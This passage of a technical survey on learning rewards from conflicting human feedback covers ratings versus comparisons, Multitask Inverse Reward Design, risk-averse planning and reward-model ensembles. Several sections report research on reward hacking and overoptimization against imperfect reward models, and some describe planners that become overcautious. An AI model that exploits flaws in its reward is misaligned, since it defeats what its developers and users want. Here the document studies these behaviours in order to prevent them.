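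### A rated 3, B rated 4, and A preferred

The table shows the rewards that minimise this loss for the two ratings and the one comparison. Throughout, β_P, β_R and v are all 1, and the cutpoints are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The last column shows the result if the ratings are 1 and 5 instead and annotators still prefer A.

| Model of the ratings | A rated 3, B rated 4 | A rated 1, B rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
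| Regression | tie | B ahead by 2.2 |
| Cutpoints | A ahead by 0.6 | B ahead by 1.0 |
| Conversion to pairs | tie | tie |

Regression on the ratings alone would put B ahead by one point. Adding the comparison pulls the two rewards together until both are 3.5. When the ratings differ by one point, the combined fit puts A ahead only if β_P · v is greater than 1, which requires noisy ratings or reliable comparisons. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.5 instead of 1, B leads by 0.7. If β_P is 2 and the standard deviation is still 1, A leads by 0.3.

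The cutpoint model puts A ahead partly because it assumes noisier ratings than regression does. Its logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and regression with that much noise would also put A ahead. Converting ratings to comparisons produces a tie in both columns because a one-point gap and a four-point gap each become a single win for B.

As in the merging example, the assumed noise levels determine how the conflict is resolved. A reward of 3.5 for both answers looks the same as it would if the ratings and comparisons had agreed that the answers were equally good.

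### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate individual answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

| Outcome | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
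|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

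Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority verdict of three others, counting half agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Scoring the human results in the table the same way gives about 63%, so by this measure changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

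The feedback format may still have systematic effects. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those rating the answers marked it down for being dense. Bansal and colleagues also found that ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when the answers were close in quality, and suggest that people then give more weight to particular qualities, such as accuracy over coherence.

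Coarse rating scales cause some of the conflicts between an AI judge's scores and its pairwise comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the scores and comparisons of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model conflicted on 23% of pairs, counting ties. Using a finer scale, and the judge's probabilities instead of only its top choice, reduced this to 15% without new human feedback.

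When two answers have nearly identical scores, forcing a choice between them can produce a winner even if the judge has no stable preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges often reversed their choice when they repeated such a comparison.

### The format can decide which model wins

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings, using regression, and another on its comparisons, using Bradley-Terry. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then assessed the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

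When people judged by comparison, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, answers picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and answers picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model improved on Alpaca by 5.0 percentage points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. The comparison-trained model no longer had a clear lead, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that training on ratings is better.

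The comparison-trained model had 46,500 labels and the ratings-trained model had 24,600. This difference may explain part of the comparison-trained model's lead under the first test, but not why the lead disappeared under the second. The type of loss is also unlikely to explain the pattern, which remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same feedback format may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved. The experiment kept the formats separate, so it does not show how to combine them.

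### Both formats for the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) combined ratings and comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which added comparisons to the answers in HelpSteer2. For each of about 10,000 prompts, normally at least three annotators rated two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but could reject both answers as invalid.

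Here the formats agreed much more closely than in the study by Bansal and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. The same annotators gave both kinds of feedback, and they rated the two answers one after the other, so their ratings were already partly comparative. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, which removes much of the noise. Even so, when two answers had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

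The researchers multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. This "scaled" loss counts one strong preference as three slight ones, the reverse of tempering. They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each one on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

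| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Training on ratings alone worked about as well as training on comparisons alone, and the best result came from initializing the scaled Bradley-Terry model with the trained regression model. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights between these two stages then raised the score to 94.1, the highest among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. That ranking is now out of date, but the table is still useful for comparing training methods because all the models in it had the same starting point.

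A second round of training helped when it used about 6,800 new comparisons but not when it reused the old ratings converted to pairs, so the gain came from new information. The comparisons were also better data for training a policy. Models trained on them directly with DPO scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval, an automated test of answer quality, compared with 32.6 for models trained on the converted ratings.

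The experiment provides little evidence about how to resolve conflict. Before training, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators' preferences varied most, and another 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. Restoring the first group lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7. None of the tests isolated the pairs in which the higher-rated answer lost the comparison. For those pairs, the second stage trains the model to match the comparison, and the rating affects the result only through the model's starting point.

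The order also mattered because Bradley-Terry rewards in this study ranged from about −35 to 5, while the regression targets ranged from 0 to 4, so a regression stage that starts from those rewards begins with very large errors. The low score for the reverse order is therefore not evidence that comparisons deserve more trust.

The improvement from 93.0 to 93.7 is also small. For each training run, the researchers tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best one, which can inflate small differences. When they removed 42 prompts that shared a phrase with the benchmark, the combined model's score fell to 93.3.

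Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that weights of 1, 2 and 3 do not follow from any model of how people choose between "slightly better" and "much better". They instead learn cutpoints from the data and apply them to the difference in reward between two answers. Their method matched or beat the hand-set weights on several benchmarks by making better use of the same labels, without additional feedback or a second format to reconcile.

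### Learning from the order of the ratings

Ratings have a natural order even when the distances between them mean little. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only this order in their method, R4, which learns from ratings of trajectories. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one trajectory from each rating category, for example "bad", "neutral" and "good".
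2. Add up the rewards that the model predicts along each trajectory.
3. Rank the totals with a smooth approximation of sorting, so that small changes in the model produce small changes in the ranks.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings.

If trajectories rated 1, 2 and 0 receive the ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), gives each category fixed boundaries and pulls every predicted total towards the midpoint between them. This can rule out the true reward function, because trajectories with the same rating may differ in quality. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people never misrate a trajectory, R4 keeps exactly those reward functions that put the categories in the right order.

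In a study of R4, eight people gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for a target and a one-legged robot hopping. Seven people rated the arm task and six rated the hopping task. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and earned more of the task's built-in reward than agents trained with RbRL (p < 0.006). Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

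Both methods learned from the same ratings, so R4's advantage came from its loss and not from more data. Participants made no comparisons, so the advantage also did not come from resolving a conflict between formats. In simulations, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons. Each method received the same number of labels, but a comparison requires a person to watch two trajectories instead of one.

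The participants chose how many rating categories to use, from 4 to 12, so a 3 from one person may mean something quite different from a 3 from another. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate reward models for each participant. A designer who pools ratings from many people could give each person their own cutpoints. With shared cutpoints, differences in how people use the scale may look like conflicts between their ratings and their comparisons.

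## Discounting both sources and keeping several rewards open

Most methods so far settle a conflict by deciding how much each source counts, and many end with a single reward function. A designer with no reason to trust either source can instead widen the learner's belief to cover several rewards, and have the agent act so that it can still pursue whichever one proves right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues develop this approach for cases like that of Alice, who asks for avocado toast but keeps choosing cake.

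### How combining two rewards can invent a compromise

Let x be how much more Alice wants cake than toast. Suppose one source estimates x as 3 and the other as −3, and the learner assumes that each estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, multiplying the two likelihoods gives a Gaussian posterior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. This posterior gives an 84% probability to values between −1 and 1, whereas using either estimate alone would give that range only 2%. The posterior is also narrower than it would be with either estimate alone, and it would be just as narrow if the two estimates had been identical.

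The result also depends on how likely very large errors are, which designers can rarely check. Under some assumptions, the two estimates produce a confident compromise. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, however, every value between −3 and 3 is equally probable. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, which makes very large errors more likely, the posterior has two peaks close to the original estimates.

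Averaging the rewards themselves has a similar problem. Suppose one reward gives cake 1 point and toast 0, the other does the reverse, and both give a walnut pastry 0.6. The pastry averages 0.6 and the other two average 0.5, so the agent serves the pastry, which neither source would have recommended. This may be a bad choice if Alice is allergic to nuts. Neither reward accounts for nuts, but an agent that followed either one alone would have served her something without them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use an abstract choice with the same structure to show that adding rewards can lose something that both sources' behaviour has in common.

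### When it helps to keep several rewards open

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent careful. The blog post *probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* explains that an agent that gives two rewards a probability of one half each, and expects to learn nothing more about them, acts as if it were maximising their average. In the merging example, a car with this belief expects 0.5 points from either kind of merge, so it has no reason to prefer one.

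This changes if the car can wait for the driver to say which merge they want. If the delay loses 0.2 points, waiting yields 0.8 points. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore assume an agent that has to earn reward now, learn more about the reward, and avoid actions that would prevent it from pursuing the right reward later. It cannot do all its learning first because, as they point out, nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake.

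They consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and set out four requirements for the combined belief:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If each source has a few wrong weights, and the errors are independent, the true reward is probably one of these mixtures.
- It should include rewards that make intermediate trade-offs between features.
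- It should preserve behaviour on which the sources agree. If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- It should lead to each source's preferred behaviour about equally often, so that a reward with larger numbers does not drown out the other.

They illustrate intermediate trade-offs with an assistant that books flights. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought the cheapest. If saving an hour is worth $1 to her, the five-hour flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the two-hour flight is best. The assistant should keep all four flights as options until it can check with her.

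A learner that includes every mixture of weights may not preserve behaviour that both sources agree on. The more it allows for errors in both sources, the less it can conclude from their agreement.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues build on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably checked that the reward produced good behaviour in a training environment. If that environment contained no lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot should consider both possible.

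Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extended this to several written rewards, one for each environment, by treating them all as observations of one true reward. Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) instead allows the two input rewards to be suited to two different tasks, and looks for rewards that explain a mixture of the resulting behaviours. To produce one candidate reward, it follows these steps:

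1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each one comes from a near-optimal agent for the first input reward with probability b, and otherwise from a near-optimal agent for the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating the procedure gives a collection of candidate rewards, which serves as the learner's belief. In the experiments, both parameters of the Beta distribution were 0.5, which favours extreme proportions, so in about 41% of draws, more than nine-tenths of the trajectories come from one source.

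If b is 0.7 in the merging example, about 70% of the simulated merges are fast. With a β of 1, the reward that reproduces this behaviour is 0.85 points higher for a fast merge than for a cautious one. Another draw might favour cautious merges.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that the behaviour produced by any candidate reward θ is a convex combination, or weighted average, of the behaviours produced by the two inputs:

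F(θ) = α · F₁ + (1 − α) · F₂, with α between 0 and 1.

F lists the average total of each feature when a near-optimal agent follows the reward. The proof relies on the third step, which finds a reward whose near-optimal behaviour has the same feature averages as the simulated trajectories. The proof assumes those averages are exact, so in practice the method needs enough trajectories to estimate them accurately.

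If both input behaviours have the same average for some feature, every candidate's behaviour has that average too. In the menu example, both inputs lead to food without nuts, so every MIRD reward does as well.

The true reward is also assumed to be a weighted sum of features, so the true value of following θ is α · V₁ + (1 − α) · V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the true values of following the two inputs. This guarantees that following θ is at least as good as following the worse input. If cake is really worth 10 to Alice, toast 4 and the walnut pastry −20, then following any MIRD reward earns between 4 and 10 on average, while following the averaged reward earns −20. However, the theorem only covers an agent that follows one sampled reward, not one that first averages the samples.

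MIRD also does not account for how much evidence supports each input. Suppose the driver's demonstrations yield a reward for fast merges and the comparisons yield a reward for cautious ones. With equal Beta parameters, MIRD mixes the two behaviours evenly whether there were six demonstrations or six hundred. A designer who trusts one source more can make the parameters unequal, but this again means setting a weight by hand.

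### Comparing seven ways to combine rewards

MIRD only covers behaviour between that of the two inputs, so it can miss a reward that combines correct weights from both. A variant called MIRD independent features (MIRD-IF) follows the same procedure but simulates agents for every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other, including the two inputs themselves. Its worst-case guarantee is weaker, because the worst of these rewards may be worse than either input. The number of rewards also doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, so twenty such features give more than a million.

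Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two versions of MIRD with five simpler methods:

- The additive method adds the rewards, with a chosen weight on one of them, and keeps only the sum.
- The Gaussian method treats both inputs as noisy measurements of the true weights, as in the calculation for cake and toast above.
- One convex-combination method keeps all weighted averages of the two inputs.
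- A broader version keeps all weighted averages of the feature-by-feature mixtures.
- The uniform points method picks one of those mixtures at random.

| Method | Preserves agreed behaviour | Includes mixtures of feature weights | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | no | yes | yes | no |
| Averages of the inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
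| Averages of the mixtures | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

"Strong" means that the method preserves every feature of behaviour on which the inputs agree. "Medium" means that it preserves behaviour only if the inputs agree on all features, and "weak" means that it does so only if all the mixtures also lead to that same behaviour. No method both provides strong preservation and includes all the mixtures.

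### Tests in a simulated kitchen

The experiments used a small gridworld where an agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. The agent cannot undo any of these steps, so making dough rules out using that flour for pasta but leaves both cake and toast possible.

The agent used a modified form of attainable utility preservation, a planning method that discourages actions with a large impact. For each candidate reward r, let Q_r(a) be the total future reward the agent could still get after action a. The impact of the action is

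impact(a) = average over r of max(Q_r(do nothing) − Q_r(a), 0).

The agent picks the action with the highest expected future reward minus a multiple of this impact. The penalty counts only losses and applies to the next action, not the whole plan. The agent can therefore begin a plan that would eventually close off some options and stop just before the step that does so.

In the first test, one input gave 3 points for cake, none for toast and 1 for pasta. The other gave none for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. If each source might have a wrong weight, the true reward could give no points for cake or toast, so the agent should save the flour for pasta. Agents using the Gaussian method, averages of the mixtures, uniform points or MIRD-IF all saved the flour. With MIRD or averages of the inputs, the agent made dough, and with the additive method it went on to make cake or toast.

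Krasheninnikov and colleagues then judged the same setting by the opposite standard. Both inputs rank something made from dough above pasta, so an agent that acts on this agreement should make dough. MIRD and averages of the inputs now succeeded, and the four methods that had saved the flour failed. No experiment can show which standard is right, because that depends on how likely it is that both sources are wrong about the dish they rank higher.

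In another test, the sources agreed. One input rewarded only cake. The other came from an algorithm that infers preferences from how people have left a room, and it gave cake a small positive reward because the kitchen already contained one. The agent made a cake under every method except the Gaussian one. The Gaussian belief about the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent didn't make one. A method can therefore be too cautious even when the sources agree.

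The last test used one input that gave toast 1 point and another that gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points. The agent was supposed to make dough and then stop. With the additive method, it always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward was least likely to determine what the agent did, but the agent sometimes did nothing. If every simulated trajectory in a sample showed toast, the inferred reward could penalise cake and even dough.

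Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated each test with only five random seeds and mostly wrote the input rewards by hand, so no real person's statements and choices were in conflict. They did not test whether the resulting beliefs help an agent ask better questions, which was the main reason for including intermediate trade-offs.

MIRD also requires a model of how the environment works and a complete list of its states. Using neural networks for inverse reinforcement learning would remove some of these restrictions, but each sample from the belief requires a complete run of the learning algorithm, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn could require too much computation to be practical. They suggest Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty in their weights, as a possible alternative.

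### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Another way to use a belief over several rewards is to choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one. In their lava experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew possible rewards from the robot's belief and looked for the trajectory with the highest minimum score. The robot mostly avoided lava, even though its designer had forgotten to penalise it. But the researchers acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, "like a giant pot of gold".

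Taking a minimum also requires the rewards to have a common reference point. Suppose we add 5 points to every outcome under "cautious", so a cautious merge is worth 6 and a fast one 5. A driver with this reward still prefers the cautious merge by one point. Under "fast", a cautious merge is still worth 0 and a fast one 1. The worst case is now 1 for a fast merge and 0 for a cautious one, so the car merges fast only because we added an arbitrary constant.

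Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by assigning a value of zero to the average behaviour in training. Minimax regret avoids having to choose a reference point. It measures how far each option falls short of the best one under the same reward, then chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall across rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) cautions that a small regret over one set of options does not generally carry over to another set.

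Pure worst-case planning can also be far too cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises

c · (expected return) + (1 − c) · (average return in the worst 5% of cases),

where the cases are rewards drawn from the posterior and the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. The second part is known as conditional value at risk, and the 5% is adjustable. At c = 1 the agent ignores risk, and at c = 0 it looks only at the worst cases. The best policy is the solution of a linear program, which a computer can find efficiently in environments with a few thousand states.

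BROIL can also measure returns relative to the demonstrator's. As *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains, the agent then tends to imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and outperform the demonstrator where it is clear. In one gridworld, a demonstration did not show how bad it was to cross red cells. Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior than a worst-case method and a method that ignored risk.

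BROIL protects only against rewards that still have meaningful probability under the posterior. In the original merging example, "fast" has a probability of 88%. If c is below 0.57, the best policy picks each merge with probability one half, because this guarantees half a point under either reward. With sixty demonstrations and forty comparisons, however, multiplying the likelihoods makes "cautious" so improbable that it has practically no effect on the worst 5%, and the car merges fast whatever c is. A risk-averse planner therefore doesn't make up for an overconfident posterior, and would need a broader distribution over rewards, such as the one MIRD produces.

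Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from one imperfect reward instead of a posterior. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the imperfect one on the behaviour of a reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards scores it lowest. To limit overcaution, they also give a version restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

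In five test environments, including one with a language model, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. This measure favours the new method, which optimises worst-case returns, but its returns under the true reward were also competitive. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

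### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, researchers usually represent uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they deliberately made 25% of its labels wrong.

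With these noisy labels, selecting the best of many answers with an ensemble produced up to about 75% more true reward than selecting with a single model. When there were very many answers to choose from, the mean began to select ones with lower true reward, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent this.

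Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three rules:

cautious reward = −κ · log(average of exp(−r/κ)).

The result approaches the mean of the scores as κ grows and the minimum as κ shrinks towards zero. If two models score an answer at 3 and −1, the formula gives about −0.3 at κ = 1. For scores that follow a Gaussian distribution, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ. This Gaussian expression can be a poor approximation when there are only two scores. In the example above, it gives −3 at κ = 0.5, which is below both models' scores, while the exact formula gives about −0.7.

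The five models in the study by Coste and colleagues differed only because of chance in their training, not because of conflicting feedback. A designer could apply the same rules to one model trained on demonstrations and another trained on comparisons, but would first have to put their scores on a common scale.

### Errors that both sources share

Neither MIRD nor an ensemble can correct an error that all its inputs share. MIRD preserves behaviour that its two inputs agree on, so if both lead to the same harmful behaviour, every candidate reward will too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found the equivalent problem in language models, where ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed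 only in fine-tuning.

Adding more models has limited value if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J evaluators:

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of each evaluator's error and ρ the average correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of additional evaluators can reduce it by more than half.

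Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If two evaluators both give an answer 5 points, its true quality may be 5, or it may be 3 with both evaluators 2 points too generous. The scores are the same in both cases, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. In the merging example, a driver might forget about motorcyclists both when demonstrating merges and when comparing recordings. The demonstrations and comparisons would then agree, and a learner that widens its belief only where they conflict would not allow for both being wrong.

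## Detecting disagreement, then abstaining or asking

A learner that always widens its belief can be too cautious when the sources agree, like the kitchen agent that made no cake. If it tests for conflict first, it can combine compatible feedback as usual and be cautious only when the feedback conflicts.

### Predicting one source from the other

A simple test is to fit the learner to one source and see how well it predicts the other. If y_D stands for the demonstrations and y_P for the comparisons, the predicted probability of the comparisons is

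P(y_P | y_D) = Σ P(r | y_D) · P(y_P | r),

where the sum runs over the candidate rewards.

In the merging example, a learner fitted only to the six demonstrations gives each cautious answer about a 27% chance and four in a row only a 0.6% chance. Getting three or more out of four has about a 6% chance, so with this few comparisons only a unanimous result is unlikely enough to suggest that the comparisons and demonstrations disagree.

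The learner must predict the comparisons before it uses them. If it fits all ten answers first, the probability of "fast" falls to 88% and the probability of four cautious comparisons rises to 3.9%, so the conflict looks much milder. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) explains that the most widely used Bayesian check reuses the data in this way and therefore reports too few problems. Holding data out avoids this but can require much more computation.

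### Comparing the beliefs from each source

*Node-splitting* compares beliefs instead of predictions. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) presents it as a general check for Bayesian models. The analyst makes two copies of a parameter that both sources inform, x₁ and x₂, and estimates each copy from one source alone. Then

p = P(x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0), and the conflict p-value is 2 · min(p, 1 − p).

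In the cake-and-toast example, one source estimates Alice's preference for cake at 3 and the other at −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so the conflict p-value is about 0.00002. If the estimates were 1 and −1, the p-value would be 0.16, which is unremarkable.

A designer who runs many such tests will get false alarms. Six feedback types make 15 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% threshold will produce 0.75 false alarms on average even if none of the types disagree.

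Node-splitting also doesn't show what kind of error caused the conflict. Yang and colleagues add a parameter α that represents a suspected fault and measure how steeply the log probability of the data changes as α moves away from its default. In the merging example, α could be the bias term b, with a default of 0. They tested their method on simulated data and a model of influenza severity, not on reward learning.

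Sometimes no candidate reward explains the feedback. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β together with the reward:

new belief(r, β) ∝ P(feedback | r, β) · old belief(r, β).

If every reward fits only with a low β, the robot's model is probably missing something. For example, a person may keep pushing a robot arm towards the table when none of the robot's rewards includes distance from the table. In the merging example, if both sources share one β, its best-fitting value is 0.4 under "fast" and 0 under "cautious". At a β of 0.4, the probability of "fast" drops from 88% to 69%.

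In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), robots that learned less from corrections they could not explain learned significantly fewer unintended lessons, and still learned well from relevant corrections. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that until a robot has received a lot of varied feedback, it can mistake a missing feature for slight carelessness by the person correcting it.

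### Disagreement between reward models

With neural networks, a designer can train one reward model on each source and compare their predictions. For two behaviours a and b, let Dₖ = rₖ(a) − rₖ(b) be the difference in reward according to model k. The spread across K models is

s² = Σ (Dₖ − D̄)² / (K − 1),

where D̄ is the average difference. Raw scores would be misleading because comparisons leave each model's zero point arbitrary. The models also need a common scale.

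In the earlier averaging example, one model scores the fast merge 3 points higher and the other scores it 1 point lower, so D̄ is 1 and s is 2.8. An averaged reward keeps only D̄, so the result is the same as if both models had scored the fast merge 1 point higher.

Reward models disagree somewhat even when they are trained under identical conditions. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten this way, and the median variance of their scores for preferred answers ranged from 3.8 for chat prompts to 5.1 for safety prompts. To detect conflict between feedback sources, a designer should therefore train several models per source and check whether the gap between sources is large compared with the spread within each.

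A single reward model trained on all the feedback is poor at detecting disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and tested whether small differences in predicted reward could identify the disputed pairs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random disputed pair above a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, even when trained on every individual judgement.

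Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each answer scored 0.55 to 0.65. The best versions lost little or no accuracy in predicting preferences, but they still missed many disputes. These disputes were between people, not between one person's demonstrations and comparisons.

### More data, more confidence

A joint posterior can become more certain as contradictory feedback accumulates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two equally wrong biases, such as 20% and 80% heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds for 80% are about a million to one.

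In the merging example, sixty demonstrations and forty comparisons likewise made the learner practically certain of "fast", but raising the number of comparisons to eighty would make it just as certain of "cautious". *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) warns that a moderate change in the data can easily reverse this kind of confidence.

Conflict differs from uncertainty due to little data because collecting more data does not resolve it. Suppose the two estimates of Alice's preference for cake are 1 and −1, and we collect four times as much data from each source. Both standard deviations fall from 1 to 0.5. If the original gap was due to chance, the estimates should move closer together. If they stay at 1 and −1, the conflict p-value falls from 0.16 to 0.005, so the extra data has made the conflict clearer. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026)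 notes that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

### When to ask

Once the learner has found a conflict, it can leave out the contested feedback, abstain, take an action it can reverse, or ask the person. Asking is worthwhile if

cost of asking + expected loss after the answer < expected loss of the best action now.

Suppose the car loses one point for the wrong merge and 0.2 points for asking a question, and the driver always answers correctly. If the car gives "fast" a probability of 88%, merging fast has an expected loss of 0.12, so the car shouldn't ask. But if the designer notices the conflict and allows for a bias in either source, the probability of "fast" is about 52%, as we calculated earlier. The expected loss rises to 0.48, so the car should ask. An overconfident posterior can therefore lead the car to choose the wrong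 action and to skip a useful question.

If the driver answers correctly only 73% of the time, the expected loss after the answer is 0.27. Adding 0.2 for asking the question brings the total to 0.47, barely less than the expected loss from acting without asking. Unequal losses also affect whether to ask. If an unwanted fast merge has a loss of 10, then even with an 88% probability that the driver wants a fast merge, the expected loss is 1.2 for merging fast and 0.88 for merging cautiously. A question with a reliable answer is then well justified, despite its added loss of 0.2.

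The question also has to distinguish between the possible explanations. A fifth comparison can't do this, because the driver would give the same answer whether the demonstrations or the comparisons were biased. Choosing the query by information gain could rule out such a comparison only if the learner's belief covered biases as well as rewards. It might be better to ask the driver whether traffic had left room for a slower merge. The driver could also ride through both merges as a passenger and then choose.

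A car on a motorway may not have time to ask a question. It can stay in its lane and wait for a larger gap, which preserves both options, much as MIRD does, but only until the lane ends. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* recommends a safe baseline policy when a person gives feedback that is impossible under the robot's model.

### Abstaining at a chosen error rate

*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that designers often find it hard to specify a penalty for abstaining. Selective prediction doesn't need this penalty. Instead, the designer sets either a maximum error rate among accepted predictions or a minimum coverage, which is the share of cases the model must decide.

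*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to language models that judge pairs of answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders. Let p be the probability it gives to one of the answers being better, averaged over the two orders. Its uncertainty is the entropy −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]. If the judge gives that answer 90% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, the average is 55% and the entropy is almost at its maximum. The entropy would be the same if the judge gave 55% in both orders, so it measures doubt but doesn't identify the cause.

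The program then finds the highest uncertainty threshold at which pairs with known human preferences satisfy

errors − α · (accepted judgements) ≤ −1,

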